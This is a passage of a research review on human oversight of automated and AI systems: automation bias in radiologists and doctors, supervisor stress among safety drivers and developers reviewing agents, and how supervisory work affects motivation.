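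Seeing the machine's answer may also affect an expert's confidence. An expert's agreement with the machine looks like a second opinion, but it is weak evidence if the machine's answer determined where the expert looked and when they stopped. People also judge answers by signs that have little to do with accuracy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence that an answer was right. Experienced programmers who supervised AI agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These examples show misplaced trust, but they don't measure how much more confident an expert becomes after seeing an answer.

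### Mammograms with planted errors

An early experiment tested how radiologists respond when the displayed answer is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

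| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, correctly graded only five or six of the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong suggested grade. The inexperienced radiologists correctly graded two or three. Experience helped most when the suggested grade was too high. On the researchers' measure of how strongly these high suggestions swayed people, the inexperienced scored 4.0 and the very experienced 1.2.

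The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. Nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. Sánchez adds that the suggestions' error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of clinical software, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even veterans, but it didn't measure how often this happens at work.

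*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than those working unaided. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

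Human advisers may also have this effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary response to advice, although software can give the same bad advice to thousands of doctors at once.

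The net effect in practice also depends on how often the software is right. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and cut reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). Readers may still have overlooked some cancers because the software missed them, but these losses evidently did not outweigh the gains.

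### Doctors and chatbots

A doctor can inspect an image that software has marked, but a chatbot can supply a whole diagnosis with reasons, and checking it may take as much thought as reaching a diagnosis alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

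Doctors with the flawed set of recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw unaltered recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those three, the group with the flawed set scored about 62% for diagnostic reasoning on the other three. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

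The training clearly did not stop the chatbot's flawed advice from influencing these doctors. It may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also included no doctors working without a chatbot, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This does not show that they thought more for themselves, because they may have followed the traffic light.

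In real consultations, one trial found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from the chatbot, PreA, with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about automation bias, because a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion once in a hundred patients would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

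### Knowledge that the machine lacks

A human reviewer is most useful for catching errors that the machine makes and the person would not. Andreas Fügener and colleagues call this advantage unique human knowledge. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), they used a mathematical model, experiments and simulations to study how AI advice affects it. People who received the advice became more accurate individually, but their answers also became more alike, and they contributed less knowledge that the AI lacked. In the simulations, groups with AI advice performed far worse than groups without it, because a group gains from pooling answers only if its members make different mistakes.

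The British mammography readers show this problem among experts. The hospital needed human readers to catch the cancers that the software missed, but a typical reader found 71 of every 100 such cancers alone and only 39 with AI. A second reader who sees the same software may not find the cancers that the first one does not, because both are then likely to overlook the same tumours. A hospital that tracks only average accuracy might not notice this, since the average may rise even as readers become worse at catching what the software misses.

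### When it makes sense to check less

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even a supervisor who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers must work out how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked this out for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In that model, the best way to divide attention didn't depend on how reliable the automation was.

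Checking little can be reasonable when a machine rarely makes errors. Suppose it makes one error in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 90% of errors but wrongly flags 5% of correct results. Over 1,000 cases, the reviewer will on average flag 0.9 real errors and about 50 correct results, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. Replacing every flagged result would fix about one error and spoil about 50 correct answers.

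Having a colleague settle each flag avoids that damage but takes time. If the reviewer spends one minute on each case and the colleague spends ten minutes on each flag, 1,000 cases take about 25 hours, which works out to 28 hours for each error caught. That would be a waste for a machine that sorts routine correspondence, and a supervisor who checked only a sample of the letters would not be complacent.

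The conclusion changes when errors can do serious harm. If the one error is a lethal radiation dose, preventing it is well worth 28 hours. Supervisors may misjudge what is worth checking in such cases, because they do the checking but patients suffer most of the harm from a missed error.

The value of review also changes when errors cluster. Suppose the overall error rate is the same, but all 50 errors in 50,000 cases are among the 1,000 scans from one faulty scanner. A reviewer who checks only those scans catches 45 errors and raises about 48 false flags, so nearly half of the flags are right. The reviewer spends about 43 minutes per caught error instead of 28 hours. Lightly checking every case would waste most of the effort, while skipping review entirely would leave patients scanned on that machine with a 5% error rate.

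Real systems fail in clusters. Sánchez describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm systematically passed them over. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who reviewed patients one at a time would have had trouble seeing the pattern.

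Moray's argument also depends on the supervisor roughly knowing the error rate. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that 88% of its alerts were false. A machine's accuracy can also decline after installation, for instance if the patients change. To discover this, someone has to keep checking a sample, even when each check is unlikely to find anything.

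The 90% catch rate in the example is probably also too high. Errors and cancers are usually much more common in experiments than in real work, and people miss a larger share of what they rarely see. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the attention researcher Jeremy Wolfe writes that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, whereas two-thirds of the cases in the British experiment were cancers.

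### Rejecting good advice

Experts can also err by trusting themselves too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

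Some of them may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test which explanation was right. GPT-4 is now an old model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement on patient-care tasks.

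Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when people know it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by epocrates, found that combining people with a model helped when the people were better than the model, but adding a person made the results worse when the model was better.

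Experts are sometimes right to reject a machine's answer. A nurse is right to doubt an alert from the sepsis model, since seven in eight are false. The British mammography readers were also right to dismiss many of the software's false marks. A rejection is unjustified only if the expert had good reason to think the machine's answer was better than their own.

The order of events could partly explain why experts both follow bad advice and reject good advice. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw a suggested grade along with each image, whereas a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may defend it against the chatbot. It also matters how easily the advice can be checked. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram and dismiss it within seconds, but the absence of a mark or a persuasive diagnosis is harder to check.

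An expert who follows bad advice and one who rejects good advice have both failed to tell good advice from bad. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. A hospital also can't judge its doctors by how often they overrule the software. A doctor who overrules 10% of its recommendations might be catching mistakes or rejecting good advice, and the hospital can only find out which from the patients' eventual diagnoses.

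## Is supervising less stressful than doing the work?

Supervising can be easier on people than doing the work, but it can also wear them out. British bus drivers who supervised a self-driving minibus said they were less tired than after a normal shift. Chinese safety drivers, who watch over self-driving cars on test runs, said the job took more attention than driving did. The effect seems to depend largely on how often supervisors expect the machine to fail and whether they can take breaks. The evidence is limited because most studies asked a small group of people how they felt, and few compared the same people's stress in both roles.

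### Relief and strain

Supervising a machine that steers a bus or drafts a treatment plan takes less effort than doing the work, but it may still be tiring. Supervisors lose the activity that keeps people alert, yet they must stay ready for a failure that may never come, and they usually remain responsible for the result.

"Stress" can refer to several states here. Boredom is wanting more mental activity than the job provides. Fatigue is a loss of energy or alertness, and anxiety is worry about what might go wrong. Burnout develops from chronic stress at work and leaves people exhausted, negative about the job and less effective at it.

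In *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, a report by the self-driving car company, Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues further divide fatigue into one kind that comes mostly from poor sleep and another that comes from the task itself. Having both is worse than having one. A well-rested supervisor can therefore still become tired from hours of monotony, and more sleep wouldn't prevent it.

Boredom, sleepiness and anxiety don't always occur together. Someone watching a quiet control room at night may be bored and sleepy but not anxious, while someone supervising an unreliable car in heavy traffic may be anxious and never bored. Researchers who ask only a single question about stress could miss either problem.

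### Why watching feels like work

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews the evidence against the underload explanation, which holds that attention fails because watching for rare signals is undemanding. The evidence includes measurements of brain activity and people's own reports.

Researchers usually collect those reports with two questionnaires. In the NASA Task Load Index, people rate how much mental and physical effort a task took, how rushed and frustrated they felt, and how well they think they did. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire measures engagement with the task, distress and worry. After a watch, people typically report less engagement and more distress, and both changes are larger when the task is harder. They attribute most of the workload to mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Even a dull task can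 create time pressure, because the observer can't slow the display down.

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues used both questionnaires to test whether people miss signals because they stop making an effort. They favored the explanation that people's attention becomes depleted.

But a high workload rating doesn't rule out boredom. Watching a dull display takes effort partly because the mind tends to wander. Observers' loss of engagement resembles boredom and their distress resembles strain, so they probably experience both.

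These experiments also can't show that supervising is more stressful than doing the work. They mostly compare people before and after a watch, or easy watches with hard ones, and looking for a double step on a dial has no manual version to compare it with. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a dispute about how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, attributes the results to artificial displays, which he says bore people and take away their sense of control. Warm and others reply that even with a well-designed display, automation turns an active operator into a monitor. Military drone missions give this reply some support, because they are real work and are often monotonous enough to make operators bored and tired.

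Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, reproduced the monotony of supervision in a simulator. Participants supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Over the session, participants generally reacted faster to events but became less able to keep their attention on the task.

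Some distracted people still performed well in this kind of task, including the second-best performer. That may be because the system generated the events that needed a response, so people could look away and come back. A driver gets no such prompt when the car fails to detect an obstacle.

### Safety drivers and shuttle operators

Studies of people who supervise vehicles for a living test this question better than studies of volunteers in a simulator. Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed safety drivers in China (*Work with AI and Work for AI*, 2023). Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed bus drivers in Oxfordshire towards the end of each of two trials (*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, 2024). Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues used questionnaires, body sensors and eye tracking to study shuttle operators in Linköping, Sweden (*Exploring the operator experience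 in automated shuttles*, 2025).

| Study | Supervisors | Vehicles and roads | Time in the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 26 safety drivers from eight companies | Test cars on city streets | Usually up to an hour, with regular breaks |
| Flower and colleagues | Six bus drivers | A minibus on a business park loop, then on a 10-kilometre round trip to a railway station | One or two hours, then a swap with a colleague |
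| Ahlström and colleagues | Eight bus drivers | Shuttles on a university campus and in a suburb, at about 13 km/h | Short breaks as needed |

Twenty-four of the Chinese drivers said they had to pay much more attention than when they drove manually. Few noticed their attention slipping, even on long drives, and one said that the longer you drive, the more tense you become. Another found the work "very brain-intensive" and was very tired by the end of the day. Chu and colleagues think the short stints and unpredictable traffic may have kept the drivers attentive, but add that some may not have wanted to admit to lapses.

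The drivers had concrete reasons to be anxious. After a software update, they often had only a rough idea of how the car would behave. Other motorists stopped in front of the test cars to see how the cars would react. One driver nearly hit an obstacle after an engineer had said the car was fixed, and prayed every morning to come home safely. Eight drivers said their companies punished or even dismissed people for accidents.

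How a driver felt also depended on the quality of the machine. One driver had worked for two companies. At the first, the cars braked abruptly and the driver often finished the day in a bad mood. At the second, the cars ran smoothly and the driver felt much better. This is only one person's account, but since the same person did the same job at both companies, differences between drivers can't explain the change in mood.

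Some of the British bus drivers were frightened at first too. One was so alarmed by how fast the minibus picked up speed that he took control at every junction and roundabout. The fear soon faded as the drivers got used to the minibus and the engineers improved it. None of the six found the work boring or had trouble concentrating, and they reported being less tired than after a normal bus shift.

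Automation explains only part of that relief. The drivers no longer had to steer or work the pedals, but they also had shorter stints and fewer passengers, and they handled no cash. On the first route, the speed limit was 20 miles per hour. A fair comparison would have them drive the same minibus by hand on the same route, with the same breaks.

The six were also likely to enjoy the job. They had applied for it, and the company had picked them partly for their good records and positive attitude. They usually did it only two days a week, over trials of five and seven weeks, and were proud to be among the first. On the first route, several took control two to four times in a lap of about 12 minutes, so they never had to watch for long. Flower and colleagues suggest that the minibus's limitations may have helped the drivers by keeping them involved. If so, the work could become more boring as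 the technology improves.

The Swedish study lasted two months and measured stress more systematically. Before and after each shift, the operators rated their stress and sleepiness on scales from 1 to 9, and the researchers counted 7 or more as stressed or sleepy. No stress rating reached 7, and the average was 2.9 before a shift and 3.0 after it. The operators rated their sleepiness at 7 or more for only about 1% of shifts, although they had slept less than six hours before 27% of them.

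Those ratings could have missed sleepiness in the middle of a shift. In an earlier part of the study, operators rated their sleepiness every five minutes during two drives of about an hour each, with no breaks during either drive. Their ratings rose by slightly more than one point an hour, their blinks grew longer and their heart rates fell, though nobody had to struggle to stay awake. Breaks may have kept sleepiness low on ordinary shifts.

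Eye tracking showed that, at points on the route where safety required a look in a particular direction, the operators failed to look left 21% of the time, right 38% of the time and behind them 58% of the time. They may have seen some of what they needed to out of the corner of their eye, or trusted the shuttle to watch for them. An operator who trusts the shuttle is likely to feel calm and look around less, so low stress is good for the operator but doesn't show that they are supervising well.

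Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best case. The employer had handpicked the operators for good health and dedication, and it took fatigue seriously. The operators also spent about 40% of their working days driving a city bus or tram instead of supervising. The researchers did not report how stressed the operators were on the days they drove. Comparing those days with supervising days would have been the most direct test of whether supervising is less stressful than driving.

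### Google's early test drivers

In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who had not worked on its self-driving system, which later became Waymo, try it on motorways. The system kept the car in its lane, but they had to monitor it continuously. They had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them.

Favaro and colleagues describe a programme in which every participant had shown clear inattention by the end. Some had microsleeps (brief, involuntary moments of sleep), and some slept for extended periods. Others used their phones or laptops or took their hands off the wheel for a long time. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes but only 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes, and this pattern appeared within two weeks.

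A longer session also leaves more time for a lapse, so the comparison exaggerates how much people deteriorated. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and lapses came at a constant rate, a session would have to last about an hour and a half to have a 66% chance of a lapse. Unless the long sessions typically lasted that long, people did become less careful as they went on.

It is harder to tell whether the employees were tired or bored. Someone asleep at the wheel is clearly tired, but someone on the phone may be bored, overconfident or trying to stay awake. Favaro and colleagues note that drowsy drivers often do something else for stimulation. The employees were also not professional supervisors, and the system was far cruder than the one Waymo uses now. Their behavior is therefore better evidence of how monotonous monitoring affects people with brief training than of how it affects the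 professional safety operators who test Waymo's cars today.

### Reviewing what AI produces

Professionals who review AI output are probably more at risk of overload than boredom. Unlike people who watch a road, they rarely have to wait for something to happen, because the machine can produce work faster than they can check it.

A survey of Chinese radiologists by Liu and colleagues (2024) linked AI use to burnout, but the evidence is early and only correlational. Hospitals with overworked radiologists may be quicker to buy AI, or exhausted radiologists may rely on it more, and either could produce the link even if AI did no harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure burnout before a department adopts AI and again some months later, and compare the change with that in departments that have not adopted it.

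Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, studied a different problem, mental fatigue from AI, by surveying 1,488 workers at large American companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. These workers described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. Those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

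Bedard and her co-author Gabriella Kellerman told Axios that this fatigue is different from burnout. A finance director in the study was too drained to judge whether the work they had done with AI made sense, and had to come back to it the next day. Someone with burnout would not recover overnight. Repeated fatigue might eventually lead to burnout, but a single survey can't show whether it does.

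The 14% figure is also hard to interpret. Respondents were asked whether they had ever felt this way, so the figure doesn't show how often they did. The question's wording presented AI as the cause, although they may have had a heavy workload for other reasons. The question also combined using AI with overseeing it. The finance director had been going back and forth with an AI to develop ideas, which is closer to assistance than to supervision.

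The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* says that overseeing too many tools triggers the problem. This is plausible, but the people with the most demanding jobs may also use the most tools. *AI Brain Fry*, an article drawing on an interview with Kellerman, reports that productivity begins to fall when people use three or more tools at once. This fits the idea of a limit on how much one person can oversee, but the demands of the job could again be the cause.

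Axios also reports that AI can reduce this fatigue if it replaces routine or repetitive tasks. So the same software could affect workers' fatigue differently, depending on whether it removes dull work or adds output to check.

### Developers and their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe what the checking involves. In summer 2025, they interviewed 17 developers who supervised agents that write software. Most were experienced, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

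The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They limited what it could do, planned the task with it and then reviewed the finished code, so they supervised mostly by approving work rather than monitoring it. They broke large jobs into small ones to make the results easier to check.

Reviewing was still laborious because the developers hadn't written the code. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent quite a while working out how the code worked in order to make a very small change, such as the size of a font. When a developer asked an agent to fix a mistake, it sometimes changed other parts as well, so the developer had to review everything again. A reviewer has to build the understanding that they would have gained by writing the code, and partly rebuild it after each correction.

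Developers reduced this load with shortcuts. They skimmed the changes, treated passing tests as proof the code was right, or assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library well, and were therefore least able to spot an error. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody could check everything.

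The interviews show that reviewing is a burden, but they did not measure stress or fatigue, so it is unclear how much it strains people. A reviewer who reports little stress may have an easy job or may be taking shortcuts instead of checking properly. The calm Swedish operators, for example, often didn't look where they should have. Researchers would need to record both how reviewers feel and how many planted errors they catch.

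These developers may also have had an easier time than most, since they worked mainly at well-funded companies and gave agents fairly small tasks. With longer tasks, they would have more unfamiliar code to review at once but might have to step in less often.

### What tips the balance

A very slow or very fast pace of work can strain supervisors. Participants in the study by Cummings and colleagues had too little to do, and developers could have more code than they could read. The bus drivers in Oxfordshire had something to do every few minutes, which may be why they were neither bored nor exhausted. The early study of control systems that Bainbridge summarised also linked fast-moving processes to stress.

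A supervisor's workload depends more on how often the machines together need attention, and how much the supervisor has to remember about each one, than on how many machines there are. The participants in the simulator were responsible for several vehicles but had little to do, because the software seldom needed their input. Workers who oversee several AI agents seem to have too much to do, probably because each agent keeps producing work that needs a decision. Two agents working on unrelated projects might well be harder to supervise than ten vehicles on similar routes.

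The consequences of a mistake affect how carefully people supervise. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system that colleagues relied on, while another let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration prototype. For the Chinese safety drivers, a mistake could lead to injury as well as blame.

But danger alone doesn't make people anxious. The Google employees were on a motorway, where an error could have killed them, and some still fell asleep. The Chinese drivers faced a similar danger and stayed tense. One likely reason is that their car often failed, so they expected it to, whereas the Google employees came to trust theirs. The groups also differed in training, employment and type of road, so this is only a plausible explanation.

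If it is right, supervisors will be anxious and attentive while a machine is unreliable, relaxed once it becomes reliable, and later perhaps bored or sleepy. The British drivers went through the early part of this change, from fear to confidence, within a few months. The Swedish operators may have been further along, since most had done the job for over a year when researchers tracked their eyes. Nobody in these studies supervised a vehicle that almost never needed them, so the research can't show how people would feel after years of that.

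Supervising is probably less stressful when people can pause. The Swedish operators could take short breaks, and a developer can usually leave code unread until the next morning, but a safety driver in traffic can't look away until someone else takes over or the car has stopped. None of these studies varied breaks alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in stress is due to breaks.

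Permission to take a break may not be enough either. When Waymo asked the safety operators who test its cars about working in pairs, it found that they took pride in not showing fatigue in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report a colleague they felt close to. They also tended to take extra breaks when it suited their partner rather than when they were tired.

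## What happens to motivation in supervisory work?

Supervising tends to feel less meaningful when people can only accept what a machine proposes, or when they never learn whether their corrections changed anything. Volunteers in experiments reported this loss of meaning, and eight university tutors described something similar after reviewing an AI assistant's conversations for three months. Motivation can also rise, mainly when a machine takes over work that people dislike or leaves them the decisions they care about. Almost none of the participants were experienced professionals whose own jobs had turned into supervision, so it is uncertain how strongly either effect applies to such professionals.

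### Three theories of motivation at work

Self-determination theory distinguishes intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, from extrinsic motivation, doing it for a reward or other purpose. The theory also names three needs. Autonomy means having choices and initiating one's own actions, competence comes from succeeding at suitably hard tasks, and connection is a sense of belonging. In *Understanding and shaping the future of work with self-determination theory*, Gagné, Parker and colleagues (2022) report from meta-analyses that workers whose needs are met perform better, burn out less and are less inclined to quit.

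Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham's job characteristics model, from the 1970s, starts from the job instead of the person. It rates a job on five features:

- skill variety, or how many different abilities it uses
- task identity, or whether the worker completes a recognisable piece of work from start to finish
- task significance, or how much the work affects other people
- autonomy
- feedback on how well the work turned out

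According to *Research on the Impact of AI Introduction on Employee Creativity*, variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for it, and feedback tells them the result. Hackman and Oldham combined the five into a score:

motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Because the formula multiplies by autonomy, it implies that a job with no autonomy would motivate nobody, however varied the work was. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* draws attention to this assumption.

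*The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) is more recent and broader, and sorts the features of a job into five groups. Stimulation includes variety and problem-solving. Mastery, which has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, covers feedback and knowing what one's role is. Autonomy covers decisions, timing and methods. The relational group includes support from colleagues and contact with the people who benefit from the work. The fifth group, tolerable demands, covers a manageable workload and duties that don't conflict with each other or with life at home.

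Parker and Knight found evidence for this grouping in surveys of 1,107 and 709 workers. They surveyed 573 people three times, and each group of features predicted later job satisfaction, directly or through a step such as finding the work meaningful. This doesn't prove that the features cause satisfaction, since contented people may describe the same job more favourably.

### What the theories predict

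When software takes over the varied and skilled part of a job and the expert reviews its results, the expert uses fewer skills and no longer carries a case from start to finish. The job characteristics model therefore predicts that the work will feel less meaningful. The expert may also get less feedback. People who do a task themselves often see how each attempt turns out, but a reviewer learns little from approving a correct result and may never hear about a missed error.

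This loss of feedback lowers the score sharply because the formula multiplies the whole score by feedback, whereas it averages variety and identity with a third feature. A job that scores 5 out of 7 on every feature has a motivating potential of 125. If variety and identity both drop to 2, the score falls to 75. If only feedback drops to 2, it falls to 50. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on how Hackman and Oldham chose to combine the features. But if Hackman and Oldham were roughly right, experts can tolerate a duller job better than one in which they never find out how their work turned out.

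Of the three needs in self-determination theory, competence is most at risk. Catching a machine's error shows experts that their skill still matters, but they have fewer errors to catch as the machine improves. Their autonomy depends on whether they can overrule the machine in practice, and their connection to others depends on whether they still meet patients or clients. Under the SMART model, supervision could also have a benefit, because checking may be less demanding than doing the work.

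All three theories also imply that motivation should rise if a machine takes over a tedious task and leaves the skilled ones. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, an analysis of intensive care, projects that automating the monitoring, documentation and analysis of medical data could make the work of doctors and nurses much less varied and complete. But doctors might welcome software that did their documentation, which is laborious and tedious, whereas software that analysed the data for them might weaken their ability to anticipate complications. The analysis did not measure anyone's motivation before and after such a change.

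### Only one button to press

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a machine restricts the supervisor's choices. Their 274 online participants watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. At the end of each video the drone got into difficulty, for instance from strong wind, and the participant had to pick an action that would prevent a crash. One group could choose among all six actions. For the others, an AI system greyed out all but four, two or one, always leaving the correct action available.

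Participants who had only one available action made more correct decisions, because they could not choose a wrong one. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those who had at least two options, and these effects grew over the ten videos. Their reaction was reasonable, because a person who can only press the correct button contributes nothing. An expert who reviews a machine's work can at least reject it, so the loss of autonomy and meaning should be smaller unless approval has become a formality.

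Among participants with several options, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. Faas and colleagues present this as a reason to take motivation seriously, but doing well may itself make people feel more in control. The paper also cites an experiment by De Vreede and others in which people with permanent AI support felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could decide each time whether to see it.

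### Graders who went on grading

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, recruited 12 people who knew the work they were to supervise, unlike the drone watchers, who had never flown drones for a living. The participants were psychology researchers and computer science students with grading experience, and they took part in groups of three. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

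Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found that this saved no effort and that they couldn't get through all the answers. One psychologist knew that the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked just like exams. Experts who become supervisors may therefore start by doing their old job, which is frustrating when a machine has already done it. Some participants felt useless, bored or lazy.

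How they felt also depended on the goal they set themselves. One computer science student checked answers with full marks, which seemed most efficient, and felt guilty about taking points away. Another student in the same group looked for people who would fail because the AI had been too strict, and enjoyed the work more. This compares only two people, but it suggests that looking for a different kind of error can help a supervisor find meaning in the same task. However, a supervisor who looks only for marks that are too harsh will miss the ones that are too generous, so the most satisfying way to supervise may not be the most thorough.

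Afterwards, the groups sketched the software they would have liked. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers so nobody would feel obliged to judge each one. One participant wanted to see how confident the AI was, so they could start "where they need me most". Another group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other graders. But the participants had supervised the AI for only 20 minutes, so their complaints may partly reflect the awkwardness of a new role.

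### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

A 2026 study by Faas and colleagues followed tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant for a whole teaching term. The 159 students in a university statistics course could discuss their exercises with the assistant. Eight tutors, who also taught and graded, had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The conversations were already over, so the tutors faced no time pressure and could skip most of the 2,493 interactions.

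Stimulation, mastery and connection to others suffered most. The tutors found the reading repetitive and described it as "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". One complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. There were exceptions, and another tutor called commenting on the assistant's misbehaviour "a dopamine hit". The questionnaires didn't show a clear difference in stimulation between overseeing the assistant and tutoring, so the evidence that overseeing was dull comes from what the tutors said.

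The tutors struggled to feel mastery because they didn't know what a good assistant should do or whether their comments had any effect. People usually feel more capable with practice, but only one tutor's mastery score rose between the fifth and ninth weeks, and some scores had already fallen. Tutoring and overseeing differed most in connection to other people. At first the tutors hardly complained about losing this connection, perhaps because they still met students in class.

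The tutors still had plenty of autonomy. They could decide how to review conversations, and some wrote their own guidelines. They also found the workload manageable, although the scores for tolerable demands fell somewhat towards the end of term, when their own courses became more demanding. But it bothered them not to know whether the work was worthwhile. This fits the job characteristics model, in which plenty of autonomy can't make up for a near absence of feedback.

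### Six changes to the interface

In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software in six ways to address these problems.

| Change | What it did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Let tutors select conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued it highly and focused on the more interesting conversations |
| Peer Sharing | Let tutors post a conversation with a comment for the others | It created "a sense of community" |
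| Feedback Inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Helped with mastery, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| Save-For-Later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little needed for planning, but one tutor used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Student Messaging | Let tutors write to a student | Allowed more targeted help but little connection, since students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
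| AI Behaviour Change | Revised the assistant's instructions in line with tutors' earlier comments | Made the work seem more worthwhile, but happened only once |

Mastery scores rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. Although the tutors praised Peer Sharing, all but one rated the task as no more relational than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made tutors notice how little connection the work still offered. The tutors may also have been polite in the workshops because they were talking to the people who had built the features.

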